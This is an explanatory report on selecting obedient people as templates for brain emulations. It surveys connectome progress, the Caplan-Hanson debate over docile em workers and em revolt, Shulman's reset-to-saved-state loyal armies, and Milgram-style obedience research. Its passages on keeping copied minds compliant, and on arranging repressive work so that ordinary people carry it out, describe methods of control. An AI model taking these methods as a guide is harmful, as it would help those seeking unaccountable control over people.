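# Selecting obedient people as templates for brain emulation

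## What is a brain emulation template, and why does it matter who is chosen?

A brain emulation is software that simulates one particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one. The economist Robin Hanson calls such programs "ems" and has written at length about what a society of them might look like. Much of what he describes depends on whose brains are scanned. The template is the scanned person, or the saved state of that person's emulation, from which working copies are made. In this report, "controllers" means whoever decides which people to scan, which copies to run and what work to give them.

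*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), the fullest recent survey of the field, divides brain emulation into three steps. First, researchers record activity in the living brain, because a wiring diagram alone does not show how strongly or how fast its neurons respond. Second, they map the brain's structure, which with present methods means destroying it. After death, technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, image each slice under an electron microscope and trace every neuron from one slice to the next. Third, researchers build a model in which each neuron is a set of equations. The map determines which neurons send signals to which, and the recordings help to tune the equations' parameters. The finished program runs inside a simulated or robotic body, which supplies its senses and carries out its movements.

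An emulation differs from an AI system trained on what a person has written. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots, which learns statistical patterns from text) trained on somebody's diary. It could reproduce the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. But a diary holds far less information than the diarist's brain, and if someone asked about a childhood memory the diary didn't mention, the model's answer would probably be made up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none, because it reproduces the causes of the behaviour as well as the behaviour. Similarly, a faithful emulation should respond to an order the diarist never received as the diarist would have, including in ways the diarist never suspected, whereas a language model could only extrapolate from the text.

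The choice of person matters politically because an emulation can be copied. A human army includes timid, zealous and stubborn people in proportions that recruiters can't fully control, and each new soldier takes years to raise and train. An emulation needs to be trained only once, and its controllers can then run as many copies as their hardware allows. Every member of an army, police force or civil service could therefore start with the same person's character. The copies diverge as they have different experiences, but the controllers could stop any of them and start again from the saved state.

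Rulers depend on subordinates to make arrests and shoot people, and subordinates can refuse. In Petrograd in February 1917, soldiers of the Volynsky regiment who had fired on a crowd one day mutinied the next. Other regiments joined them, and within a week the tsar had abdicated. Copies of one person would be much more likely to all make the same choice. Suppose that one person in ten would refuse a certain order. If twenty soldiers picked at random decide independently, the chance that all twenty comply is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If the twenty are instead fresh copies of one soldier picked at random, given the same order in the same circumstances, the chance that all comply is close to 90%, and the chance that all refuse is close to 10%. This is a simplification, because real soldiers watch one another and copies with different experiences would not always agree. Still, the risk of refusal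 would depend mostly on who was copied, which gives controllers a reason to want an obedient template. Hanson and his fellow economist Bryan Caplan disagree about whether controllers would choose docile people.

### How far off is it?

Complete brain maps exist only for very small animals. Researchers have about ten maps of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues also list finished maps of the adult fruit fly, whose brain has roughly 140,000. The newest covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord. According to Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, it contains 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections, and the imaging took seven electron microscopes a year. Several teams have scanned whole zebrafish larvae, but people were still checking the tracing at the time of the 2025 survey.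 Researchers have mapped only fragments of larger brains. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece is about the same size, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as a fly's. The difference in volume is even larger, about 30 million times, according to the same team's short summary of the survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025).

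A map is also a long way from a working brain, as a much-publicised demonstration showed in March 2026. Eon Systems, a startup, connected a model of the fly brain to a virtual fly, which walked about, cleaned its head, turned towards a smell and ate. The company called this an upload. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that the brain model was based on a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues, and that Eon had not yet released the new part, which linked the model to the body. (Shiu is also a co-author of the 2025 survey and holds shares in Eon.) In the 2024 model, each neuron adds up incoming current, fires when it reaches a threshold and resets. When the researchers switched on the simulated sugar sensors, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, as it should. Tests on live flies confirmed some of the model's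 other predictions and contradicted others.

That is respectable science, but much of the model is guesswork. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, goes through what the researchers measured and what they assumed. Only the layout of the connections and the number of contacts came from the map. Another program predicted which chemical each connection uses, and the researchers gave every neuron the same threshold and timing because nobody can measure these cell by cell.

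Simulating a brain at human scale involves much more guesswork. Max Schons, who led the 2025 survey, describes the nearest attempt in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. In 2024 a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, taking about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity (1/120th of natural speed). The team inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron an average of 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. In a very loose sense, that author has already served as a template, but there is little reason to expect the simulation to share his character.

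Cost estimates are falling quickly and vary widely. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of mapping one neuron at about $16,500 for the original worm map and roughly $100 for recent zebrafish work. At $100 each, a human wiring map would cost $8.6 trillion. The short summary projects a fall towards $1 a neuron by 2030 and uses budgets of $1 billion for a mouse map and $100 billion for a human one. Schons now thinks the mouse map might take about $100 million and five years, whereas a 2023 Wellcome Trust report allowed $7 billion to $21 billion for its manual proofreading alone. Because estimates for the same animal differ this much, the human figure is best read as a rough order of magnitude. It also excludes the cost of modelling and of the machines to run the emulation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of the survey, estimate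 that a human-scale model would need one to three petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and about ten billion billion calculations a second. For a complete emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, the summary gives a total in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

The Allen Institute in Seattle, whose neuroscientist Anton Arkhipov co-wrote the survey, reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full fly and zebrafish emulations in three to eight years and a human one probably in a few decades. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) places a "functional digital twin" of the human brain on a twenty-year horizon. These forecasts may be too early, because they come from people who work in the field and want funding for it.

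Even a good model of a human brain would not be enough for controllers who pick a person for her character, because they need that character to survive emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues explicitly exclude the preservation of personality from their survey. They do mention that genetically identical flies have stable individual habits, such as a preference for turning left or right that lasts for days. A model that gives every neuron the same threshold could easily lose such habits and behave like a generic fly. Models also still largely omit neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits respond and plays a part in mood, fear and sleep. An emulation that got these wrong might reason well and remember the person's life, yet lack the readiness to obey for which the controllers chose her.

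### Obedience, loyalty, conscience and docility

Brain scanning may be decades away, but obedient people already exist, and psychologists and armies have long tried to identify them. Several different qualities look alike as long as the orders are ordinary, so it helps to be clear about which ones they were looking for.

Obedience is doing what an authority orders because the authority orders it. A clerk is obeying if she stops a family's benefit payments because the head of the office told her to, whatever she thinks of the head or the family. Destructive obedience is carrying out an order to harm someone who has done nothing to deserve it, which the psychologist Stanley Milgram set out to study in the 1960s.

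Loyalty is attachment to a person, a group or a cause, and it can lead someone to disobey. A bodyguard devoted to his president might refuse to drive him to a rally because he expects an assassin there, whereas a less devoted bodyguard might obey. Someone loyal to a country or a constitution has even more room to disobey the people in charge.

Conscience means a person's own moral standards, insofar as they can lead the person to refuse an order. A police officer who won't sign a false statement, even when her chief insists, is acting on her conscience. Conscience can also lead a person to obey. A soldier who believes that breaking an oath is among the worst things a man can do may obey for years because of that belief, even when the work is tedious and dangerous. But if he has never been given an order that conflicts with a standard he holds even more firmly, his excellent record doesn't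 show how he would respond to one.

Docility, the word Caplan and Hanson use in their dispute, is a lasting readiness to submit to others, such as an employer, a landlord or a salesman. Obedience can come from fear, habit or pay, and may end when they do, while docility is part of the person and so more likely to carry over to a copy. The drawback for controllers is that a docile person submits to whoever is in front of him, and one day that could be a rival of theirs. They would presumably prefer someone who submits only to them, which requires something closer to loyalty.

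### What a test can tell

Picking such people out in advance requires measuring personality. The standard description is the Big Five, a set of traits that psychologists usually measure by asking people how well statements describe them. Agreeableness covers warmth, trust and a dislike of quarrels; conscientiousness is being orderly, dutiful and self-disciplined; extraversion is sociability and energy; neuroticism is a tendency to anxiety, anger and low spirits; openness is curiosity and a taste for new ideas. Each trait is a scale, with most people near the middle. A person can be conscientious in this sense without having much of a conscience, as a prison camp administrator who keeps careful files might be.

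Researchers usually express how closely a trait goes with a kind of behaviour as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1, where 0 means that there is no straight-line relation and 1 means that the two rise together in a perfect straight line. Much of the later argument depends on correlations of around 0.3. Suppose scores on a test of obedience have a correlation of 0.3 with obedient behaviour, and people are divided into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half. About 60% of the higher half will be more obedient than the typical person, compared with 40% of the lower half. The test accounts for 9% of the variation in obedience between people (0.3 squared). When a test is meant to predict later behaviour, its correlation with that behaviour is called its predictive validity.

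A test's usefulness to a controller depends on the base rate and the selection ratio as well as on its validity. The base rate is the share of people who would behave in the desired way without any selection. The selection ratio is the share of candidates whom the selectors accept, so a low ratio means choosy selectors. The table shows how likely a selected person is to obey a given order if the test has a predictive validity of 0.3, assuming that test scores and the underlying tendency to obey both follow a bell curve.

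| Base rate | No selection | Best-scoring 10% | Best-scoring 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all people would obey | 50% | 71% | 85% |
| One person in 100 would obey | 1% | 3% | 8% |

If half of all people would follow an order anyway, even a weak test helps a good deal, provided that the selectors can reject nearly everyone. Someone looking for a single template can do that, but an army that needs a hundred thousand recruits cannot. If only one person in a hundred would follow the order, more than nine in ten of the people selected in the same way would still refuse it. The figures in the right-hand column may also be unreliable, because they depend on the relation between score and behaviour staying the same for the most extreme scorer in a thousand, and few studies test enough people to check.

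## Would those in control choose docile people?

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) applies ordinary economics and social science to a world in which emulations do nearly all the work. Firms in his scenario compete to copy the most productive people, perhaps a thousand or fewer, and some end up with billions of copies. Caplan (2016), his colleague and close friend, thought the book had skipped the most important question, which is whom the firms would copy. He wrote that the whole analysis depends on the answer and that no standard academic theory provides it. The two argued about it on their blogs all that summer and in front of an audience in October.

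### Caplan's case for docile templates

In his first critique, in June, Caplan started from Hanson's assumption that employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. If they can pick anybody, he asked, why wouldn't they pick the most "robot-like" people? By this he meant humble workaholics who have hardly any private life and serve their employers without complaint. Hanson pressed him for an argument, and Caplan gave one in July.

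Caplan argues that people evolved to feel sympathy for others because it helped them cooperate, so most wouldn't regard an emulation as human, and it wouldn't be treated as human under the law. He later added that he expected people to treat emulations worse than they treat other mammals, more like characters in a videogame. At the start, humans would also decide whose brains to copy and what circumstances the copies wake up in. If neither law nor morality stops them, he argues, they will follow their own interests, and slavery will be one of their options.

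To explain why slavery would pay, Caplan argues that the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that the boss doesn't know what they can do. He pointed out in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin* that an owner who threatens to execute every slave below the 90th percentile of output has to execute nine in ten, which is why owners in the past often mixed threats with rewards. Copies of one person have nearly the same abilities, so their owner could find out what a few dozen of them achieve under extreme pressure and demand as much from the rest. Choosing a docile template would cut costs further, because the owner wouldn't need the "breakers" to whom slave owners used to send rebellious slaves. Caplan also expected human control to last, because the cost of treating emulations well would grow with their numbers and docile workers are unlikely to organise a revolt. He welcomes this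 prospect because humans would be rich and safe, and he doesn't believe that emulations would be conscious.

Caplan's argument relies on both fear and docility, although each makes the other less necessary. Owners who can terrify any worker into doing her best might as well copy the most capable person available, docile or not, and they have little need for terror if their workers do their best without being asked. The case for docile templates is therefore strongest for work where threats are ineffective, which is the kind of work Hanson's main reply was about.

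### What docility would cost an employer

In *Oarsman Pay Parable*, Hanson asks how the boss of an ancient galley could make his oarsmen row hard. If he can watch each man, he can whip the slackers. If he can see only the ship's speed, he has to punish everyone or no one. If he learns only when the ship arrived, weather and luck hide most of the effect of rowing. Suppose slacking raises the chance of a late arrival from 50% to 51%, and the boss flogs the crew of every late ship. Slacking then adds one percentage point to the risk of a flogging, and the boss flogs half of the crews that row their hardest. A harsher punishment would strengthen the incentive to row hard, but hard-working crews would suffer it too.

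The captain is a harder case than the oarsmen. He chooses a route from what he hears about storms and pirates. The owner doesn't hear these reports, so he has to leave the captain some of the gain to get him to use the knowledge well. Economists call this an information rent. Resentful workers can also do damage that is hard to trace. Hanson accepts that copying would tell bosses a lot about a template's lasting abilities, but he thinks most information rents in complex jobs come from what the worker sees on the day, which copying doesn't reveal.

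This is a good argument against terror. Whether it also counts against docility depends on what a docile person does unsupervised. Peter McCluskey, a reader who commented on Caplan's July post, noted that emulations may run so fast that a human owner who checks on them once a day would leave an ordinary worker alone for three or four years of the worker's own time. He compared this to the longest sea voyages of a few centuries ago. A worker who pursued the owner's interests throughout would be extremely valuable, but a docile worker would probably submit to whichever manager was present, usually another emulation.

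Caplan's best example of complex work done in fear is the Soviet nuclear programme. He says that Stalin's leading scientists worked under threat of death, could not flee and produced a bomb quickly. When Hanson replied that Soviet and Nazi slave labour was generally unproductive, Caplan answered that the camps existed to crush enemies and had never put output first. That is a fair reply to Hanson, but the scientists also had privileges, prestige and patriotic reasons to want the bomb, so their success doesn't show how much fear contributed. They also weren't chosen for docility, so their example better supports copying brilliant people and threatening them than selecting docile ones.

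Hanson's separate objection to docile workers was that employers often want people to take the initiative, think of new things and persuade others. He wrote that tall workers can reach high shelves and short ones can crawl through small tunnels, so one advantage of a trait doesn't show that it is an advantage overall. He also said the most productive people he knew were nothing like robots. Caplan dismissed the research on motivation because it deals with workers who are free to quit. That may be a good reply about threats and rewards, but it doesn't answer this objection, because if docile people have fewer original ideas, that is presumably true whether or not they can quit.

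### The evidence from slavery and personality research

Caplan told Hanson to read the economics of slavery. Hanson then reported in *The Future of Slavery* that slaves in skilled trades, in cities and in private houses were generally treated better than field slaves, and that some earned enough to buy their freedom. Hanson attributes this to the complexity of their work. Caplan thinks house servants were treated better because people feel more sympathy for those they see every day, but he agrees that owners' imperfect information mattered for artisans.

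Hanson found no data on docility itself. In the American South, buyers paid more for men, for people with light skin or artisan skills, and for slaves guaranteed to be healthy and not to run away. They paid less for older people and for slaves whose owners had sold them by choice. He concluded that buyers had not put much emphasis on docility, but his list suggests that they cared about something close to it. A slave who won't run away is at least partly submissive, and buyers may have been wary of voluntary sales because they suspected the owner was getting rid of a troublemaker.

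Hanson also argued that ancient societies came nowhere near general slavery, putting slaves at about 10% of the population in both the Roman Empire and the American South. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) corrected the American figure to at least 25% in Tennessee and as much as 57% in South Carolina. So even without copying, a whole region could have more slaves than free people. South Carolina's economy depended on plantations, though, where Hanson agrees that close control and the threat of pain probably raised output.

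Hanson's more direct argument came from personality research, which groups docility with "submissive, dependent, pliant" in a trait called passivity. Passivity correlates most strongly with neuroticism. It also correlates positively with agreeableness and negatively with openness. Neurotic people tend to be less productive, and the value of openness depends on the job, so in most jobs today only the agreeableness associated with docility seems to benefit an employer.

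This inference doesn't hold, because two correlations don't generally establish a third. Hanson gave no sizes, but if passivity had a correlation of 0.4 with neuroticism, and neuroticism had one of −0.2 with productivity, the correlation between passivity and productivity could be anything from −0.98 to 0.82. Somebody would have to measure it directly. Hanson used dozens of articles on what makes workers productive for his book, and none of them claimed that robot-like workers did best. That is some evidence against Caplan, although researchers may never have looked for workers as docile as the ones he has in mind.

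A direct measurement would still describe people in general, whereas controllers may need only one person. Suppose that docility and ability each follow a bell curve and that the correlation between them is −0.3, which would be bad news for Caplan. A country of 100 million adults would still have about 550 people in the top hundredth for both, compared with 10,000 if the two were unrelated. Hanson's argument makes such people rarer without ruling them out. It would be much stronger if docility itself got in the way of the work, so that nobody could be extremely docile and also good at, say, running a research laboratory. (A later section looks at what is known about loyalty and competence.)

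Caplan and Hanson also tried to measure how much of *The Age of Em* depended on this question. Caplan had guessed that if he was right about docile slaves, at least 90% of the book's details were wrong, and Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan did so and lowered the figure to 80% in *Hanson's Predictions*. Many of his objections rested on his view that emulations would be robot-like. Such emulations would not form clans with their own copies, for example, because they would belong to their owners' teams, and they would never invent excuses to get out of work.

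Hanson rescored the results in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*. He set aside four of the 23 passages, two because he thought Caplan had misread them and two because they didn't contain a clear disagreement. Caplan had accepted seven of the remaining 19 and rejected 12, which made the book 63% wrong. Six of the 12 rejections came from the assumption that emulations would be robot-like, and without it Hanson put the figure at 31%. That figure assumes Caplan would otherwise have accepted all six. Leaving them out gives six rejections out of 13, or 46%. These scores show that the society would look very different if controllers chose docile people, but they aren't evidence of whether controllers would.

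By the end of July, Hanson had narrowed the disagreement to the danger of revolt. In *My Caplan Turing Test*, he argued that docility could matter more than everything else only if rebellions were frequent and expensive. In that case, owning emulations would be a bad business, and free workers would do better. Owners who avoided rebellion by choosing extremely docile workers would also be at a disadvantage, because they would lose the creativity and initiative that free workers offer.

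Even a rare rebellion, however, could do enough damage to outweigh the productivity lost by choosing docile people. In his original critique, Caplan noted that emulations might live through millennia in one human year. He calculated that if each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance over a human year would be around 40%. By Caplan's account of their October debate, Hanson eventually put the chance that emulations would exterminate mankind within a year of their creation at 30%. Anyone who believed a figure like that should be willing to give up a lot of productivity for safety. But a single firm might not, because it would keep all the profit from a brilliant, stubborn template and suffer only a small part of the damage from a general revolt. Firms would probably choose docile templates for safety's sake only if a government or an agreement among firms required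 it.

### Who would agree to a destructive scan?

Controllers can choose only from the people they can scan, and the first scans would destroy the brain. Hanson expects the earliest templates to be high earners at the peak of their careers, soon followed by very promising children. These people would volunteer in a world that forbids slavery, so they would not expect to become slaves. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson argues that either the first people scanned think of emulations as human and expect decent treatment, or somebody kills them against their will.

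Hanson returned to the point after learning that someone he respected had found Caplan persuasive. In *Imagine A Mars Boom*, he supposes that an extremely valuable material turns up on Mars and that companies must send a thousand outstanding workers there on one-way trips. In this scenario, some people on Earth regard these workers as aliens to whom ordinary morality doesn't apply. He thinks the workers would still be rich, free and famous, because the best candidates would refuse to go if they expected slavery.

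The comparison leaves out an important difference. A worker on Mars remains one person, but the people who scan a volunteer keep a file, which they or their successors could use on terms the volunteer would have refused. Hanson largely concedes this, saying that attitudes to slavery might change and that, if the law came to allow it, copies of one productive emulation could fill the whole market for slaves. His argument about volunteers therefore makes it likely that most early templates would be independent-minded people with good prospects, but not that all of them would be.

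The pool of candidates might also be quite different from Hanson's high earners. Because the cutting happens only after death, a dying person gives up little by agreeing to a scan, so the old and the terminally ill might be the easiest to recruit. A state could also scan prisoners by force, although people jailed for dissent are unlikely to be obedient.

Healthy people would need an unusual reason to volunteer. Some might believe that they would survive as the copy. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Other volunteers might accept death for the sake of a country, a religion or a political movement.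 An early call for volunteers could attract many fanatics, who would be dangerous to nearly everyone, including the controllers. A fanatic obeys as long as the orders serve the cause, and may decide that the controllers have betrayed it.

Some people might also know exactly what the controllers intended and still agree to it. Matt Cederholm, another reader who commented on Caplan's July post, suggested copying people who enjoy servitude and was sure such people exist, though he offered no evidence. A willing servant would escape Hanson's dilemma, because she would neither expect freedom nor die against her will. The controllers would still need her to be competent, but they might need only one such person.

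A small pool of volunteers makes it harder to find a highly obedient person. In the earlier example of an order that half of all people would obey, selectors with a weak test could reach an 85% chance of obedience by choosing from the top-scoring thousandth of the population. With only twenty volunteers typical of the population, the top scorer's chance of obeying would be about 72%. The volunteers would probably not be typical, and nobody knows whether people willing to undergo a destructive scan are more or less obedient than average.

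### An army from one saved state

Caplan's controllers want cheap labour. Shulman, writing six years before the dispute, was more interested in what a government might do with copies. He called a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members would sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Its controllers would test copies for loyalty and save the state of one they trusted. They would then run copies of that state for a short time, replacing each with a fresh one and deleting the old one before experience changed its opinions.

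By repeating this billions of times, a government could staff an "ideologically uniform" army, bureaucracy and police force, perhaps with enough officers to assign one to every resident. Shulman saw that such a force could stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or enforce a liberal democratic constitution, but could also create a totalitarian state that never ends. Two countries that distrusted each other could use copies to police a treaty. Inspectors from both sides would work in joint teams, each able to raise the alarm independently. The countries would regularly return the inspectors to their saved states, so that neither side could use what they had learned to plan an attack.

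Emulations meant to protect a constitution would need different templates from those meant to serve a tyranny. An officer who protects a constitution has to refuse when the president orders her to arrest the opposition, but a docile officer would probably make the arrests. Shulman's examples are people with strong commitments, such as a soldier who would die for her country and might be willing to do so a hundred million times, provided that other copies carried on her life's projects. In this report's terms she is loyal, and perhaps conscientious in the moral sense, but there is no particular reason to think she is docile. Shulman expected the best candidates to be productive, have suitable values and be relaxed about personal survival, and he recommended careful selection so that early emulations would be benevolent.

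Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, doubted that superorganisms would take over. Copies that always return to one saved state can't specialise, and there may be no easy way to merge what different copies have learned into a single mind. The version that is best on average could be much worse at each job than a specialist. He suspected that extreme loyalty would somewhat reduce mental agility, and he thought property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the same cooperation more efficiently.

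These objections are more convincing about an economy than about a police force. A laboratory would suffer badly if its staff forgot everything each week, but checkpoint guards might still do their job almost as well. Contracts are also a poor substitute for loyal police, because somebody has to enforce them. A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that the copies could disagree about most things, as long as they put the orders of a particular command above their own lives and wishes.

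A controller who wants power can therefore accept a template that a business could not. If a firm gives up a tenth of its output to get docile workers, its competitors may ruin it. A ruler may accept an army that is a tenth less effective if its soldiers won't overthrow him, unless a foreign enemy is about to invade. Hanson came close to this point when he suggested that a passion for domination might lead people to make emulations extremely docile even if docility reduced productivity. Caplan rejected the suggestion because he thought profit was a sufficient reason. Yet he had described the political motive himself in an earlier chapter, "The Totalitarian Threat", where he argued that a totalitarian regime might defend itself by genetic testing instead of searching for sceptical thoughts, because political orientation is partly heritable.

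Psychologists could settle, or at least narrow, some of the dispute before emulations exist. They could measure how much sympathy people feel for machines that plead like human beings. This would be better evidence than the episodes of *The Twilight Zone* that Caplan cited, a choice one of his readers criticized. They could also compare how well docile and assertive people do complex work, and ask who would volunteer for a destructive scan and on what conditions. Researchers can't yet determine whether the law would protect emulations, or whether firms or governments would control the first scans. These questions could matter more than anything the two economists disagreed about.

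For a ruler, though, the most useful evidence would be of a kind that neither of them looked for, such as how many people would open fire on a crowd because an officer told them to. Slave prices and productivity studies are about getting people to work, so they provide very little evidence of this.

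## How often do people obey an order to harm someone?

Psychologists can't order people to fire on a crowd to see how many obey. The nearest substitute is a series of experiments that Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University in 1961 and 1962, in which a man in a technician's coat told volunteers to give a stranger electric shocks. The shocks were fake, which Milgram took great care to hide. Psychologists have argued about the results ever since, and some have recently checked the original tape recordings to find out what happened in the room.

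### Milgram's procedure

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first version of his experiment that Milgram published. He advertised for participants in research on memory and recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50, including postal clerks, teachers, salesmen, engineers and labourers. Each man received $4.50, which he could keep whatever happened after he arrived.

At the laboratory each man met another volunteer, who was actually a 47-year-old accountant working for Milgram. The experimenter, a biology teacher playing a scientist, explained that the study was about how punishment affects learning. The two men drew slips of paper to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner, but both slips said "Teacher", so the real volunteer always became the teacher. He watched the experimenter strap the accountant into a chair in the next room and attach an electrode to his wrist.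 The experimenter told them that the shocks could be extremely painful but would cause no permanent damage.

The volunteer then sat at a shock generator with 30 switches, going from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The labels ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". Pressing a switch lit a red lamp, set off a buzz and moved a needle. To make the machine more convincing, the experimenter gave every volunteer a real shock of 45 volts.

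The lesson was a memory test on pairs of words. The volunteer read out one word with four possible partners, and the learner pressed a button to choose. After each wrong answer the volunteer had to announce the voltage, give the shock and move up one switch. The learner, an accountant following a script, got about three answers in four wrong. In this version he did not protest until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. The experimenter told the volunteer to treat silence as a wrong answer. The learner pounded again at 315 volts, and the volunteer heard nothing from him after that.

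If the volunteer balked, the experimenter used four replies, called prods, in order: "Please continue", "The experiment requires that you continue", "It is absolutely essential that you continue" and "You have no other choice, you must go on". The next time the volunteer balked, the experimenter started again from the first prod. The session ended when the volunteer still refused after the fourth prod or had given the maximum shock.

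Twenty-six of the 40 men (65%) continued to 450 volts, far more than anyone had predicted. Nobody stopped before 300 volts. Nine of the 14 who refused did so right after hearing the learner pound on the wall. With only 40 people in the sample, the true share among men like these could plausibly be from about 50% to 78%.

Many of the men sweated, trembled and stuttered, and 14 had fits of nervous laughter, although they would have lost nothing by walking out. Each took part only once, and someone who obeys in that state might well refuse to come back the next day. That would be a serious problem for an ordinary army. It would matter less to controllers who follow Shulman's plan and return each copy to its saved state after a task, because every copy would be obeying for the first time.

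### How the result changed with the situation

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, with 780 people in all. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combines the results and checks them against Milgram's handwritten data sheets. The table lists the versions that matter most for selecting obedient people. Except where noted, participants could hear the learner protesting from the next room.

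| What was different | Went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Participant read the questions while someone else pressed the switches | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Two other "teachers" urged the participant to obey | 29 of 40 | 72.5% |
| Learner only pounded on the wall (the first published study) | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Learner shouted from the next room | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Learner had heart trouble; shabby office in the town of Bridgeport instead of Yale | 19 of 40 | 47.5% |
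| Learner sat in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Participant held the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Experimenter left the room and could only be telephoned | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Two experimenters disagreed about whether to go on | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Two other "teachers" refused to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Participant chose the voltage, with no order to raise it | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

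The other "teachers" all worked for Milgram. The figure for the two experimenters comes from the second part of that version, because the first part ended at 150 volts, before everyone had a chance to refuse.

In two further versions, going to 450 volts meant disobeying the experimenter. In one, he told the participant to stop while the learner insisted on continuing. In the other, the experimenter and the learner swapped places. All 40 participants (20 in each version) stopped. They were evidently obeying the experimenter in particular rather than giving in to whoever insisted, so they were less docile than one might conclude from the 65% figure.

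Some of the differences in the table could be due to chance. Two versions differed only in the actors who played the experimenter and the learner, yet 26 of 40 people obeyed in one and 20 of 40 in the other. Moving the experiment from Yale to Bridgeport made a similar difference, which textbooks often cite as evidence that people obey more at a prestigious institution. The drop from 62.5% to 10% when two peers refused is much too large to be due to chance.

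Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 versions of Milgram's experiment, leaving out the two in which obeying meant stopping. Of the 740 participants, 323 (43.6%) went to the end. That average has no meaning outside the laboratory, because it depends on how many easy and hard situations Milgram happened to include. They also estimated how much each of 14 features changed the odds of obedience when the others stayed the same, and eight had a reliable effect. Their estimates imply that two refusing peers cut the odds by about 92%, and that the experimenter's absence cut them by about two-thirds. The participant's sex, the learner's heart trouble and the move to Bridgeport made no reliable difference. On a common if imperfect measure, all the features together accounted for about 30% of the variation in who obeyed. The rest must come from chance, unrecorded details and the differences between people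 that a selector would hope to exploit.

Controllers could also use the table to decide how to arrange the work. Almost everyone continued when another person pressed the switches. Scientific American describes a pilot study with a similar result, in which the learner gave no sign of how he was reacting. Much of the work of repression, such as keeping a list of names or driving prisoners to a camp, is done at a similar distance from the harm, and many ordinary people would probably do it. The hard posts to fill are those where the officer sees the victim and gets no help from a superior.

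### Where people stop, and whether they still obey

In most versions of Milgram's experiment, the learner first demanded to be let out at 150 volts. Dominic Packer (2008) combined data from eight versions and found that people were more likely to refuse at that point than at any other. Refusals did not rise in step with the learner's cries of pain, so people seem to have been responding to his withdrawal of consent. The wall-pounding in the first study may have had the same effect. In a Yale version in which the learner mentioned heart trouble, 33 of 40 people went past 150 volts, and 26 of those 33 (79%) went to the end.

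In 2009, Jerry Burger used this pattern to repeat the experiment without its most distressing part. He stopped everyone at 150 volts and counted those who were ready to continue after the learner's first demand for release. Of 40 people, 28 (70%) were ready, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's heart-trouble version, a difference that could be due to chance. If those 28 had continued at the same rate as Milgram's participants, about 55% of the 40 would have reached 450 volts, though this is a guess. Burger also excluded people whom the experiment might have distressed, which may have raised or lowered the result.

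Burger tested another 30 people after they had watched someone else refuse, and 63% were still ready to continue. Burger, quoted in Econlib (2017), found it notable that the refusal made no apparent difference, because participants could see that nothing bad happened to the person who stopped. The result is surprisingly different from Milgram's, where only 10% continued after two people refused. Perhaps one rebel is much less effective than two, or perhaps it mattered that Burger's rebel quit early, before the learner had asked to leave. A commander might therefore keep control of the other soldiers after one refuses, but a second refusal could make losing control much more likely.

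Dariusz Doliński and colleagues (2017) ran a shortened version of Milgram's experiment in Poland with 40 men and 40 women. The shock generator had ten switches, and 72 of the 80 participants (90%) pressed the last one. This percentage isn't quite comparable with Burger's, because Doliński's team counted people who pressed the tenth switch, while Burger counted people who were willing to continue after it. Even so, the two studies make it hard to argue that Milgram's result was limited to America in the early 1960s.

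People obey even more often when the harm is slight. The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar reports in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* that only 27 of about 800 volunteers disobeyed when she ordered them to give someone real shocks, 21 of them because they did not want to hurt the other person. The shocks were mildly painful and the person receiving them had agreed to it, so many of the orders may not have been wrong. The high obedience was a problem for Caspar because she wanted to study people who refuse.

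### What the critics found in the archive

The most damaging objection is that many participants realised the learner was not being hurt. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) examines an analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, that Milgram never published. Murata found that in 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed the learner was in pain gave lower shocks on average than those who had doubts. PsyPost reports that in recorded conversations after their sessions, most obedient participants justified themselves by saying they had not thought the learner was really being harmed. Gina Perry concludes that people were making commonsense judgements about a doubtful situation.

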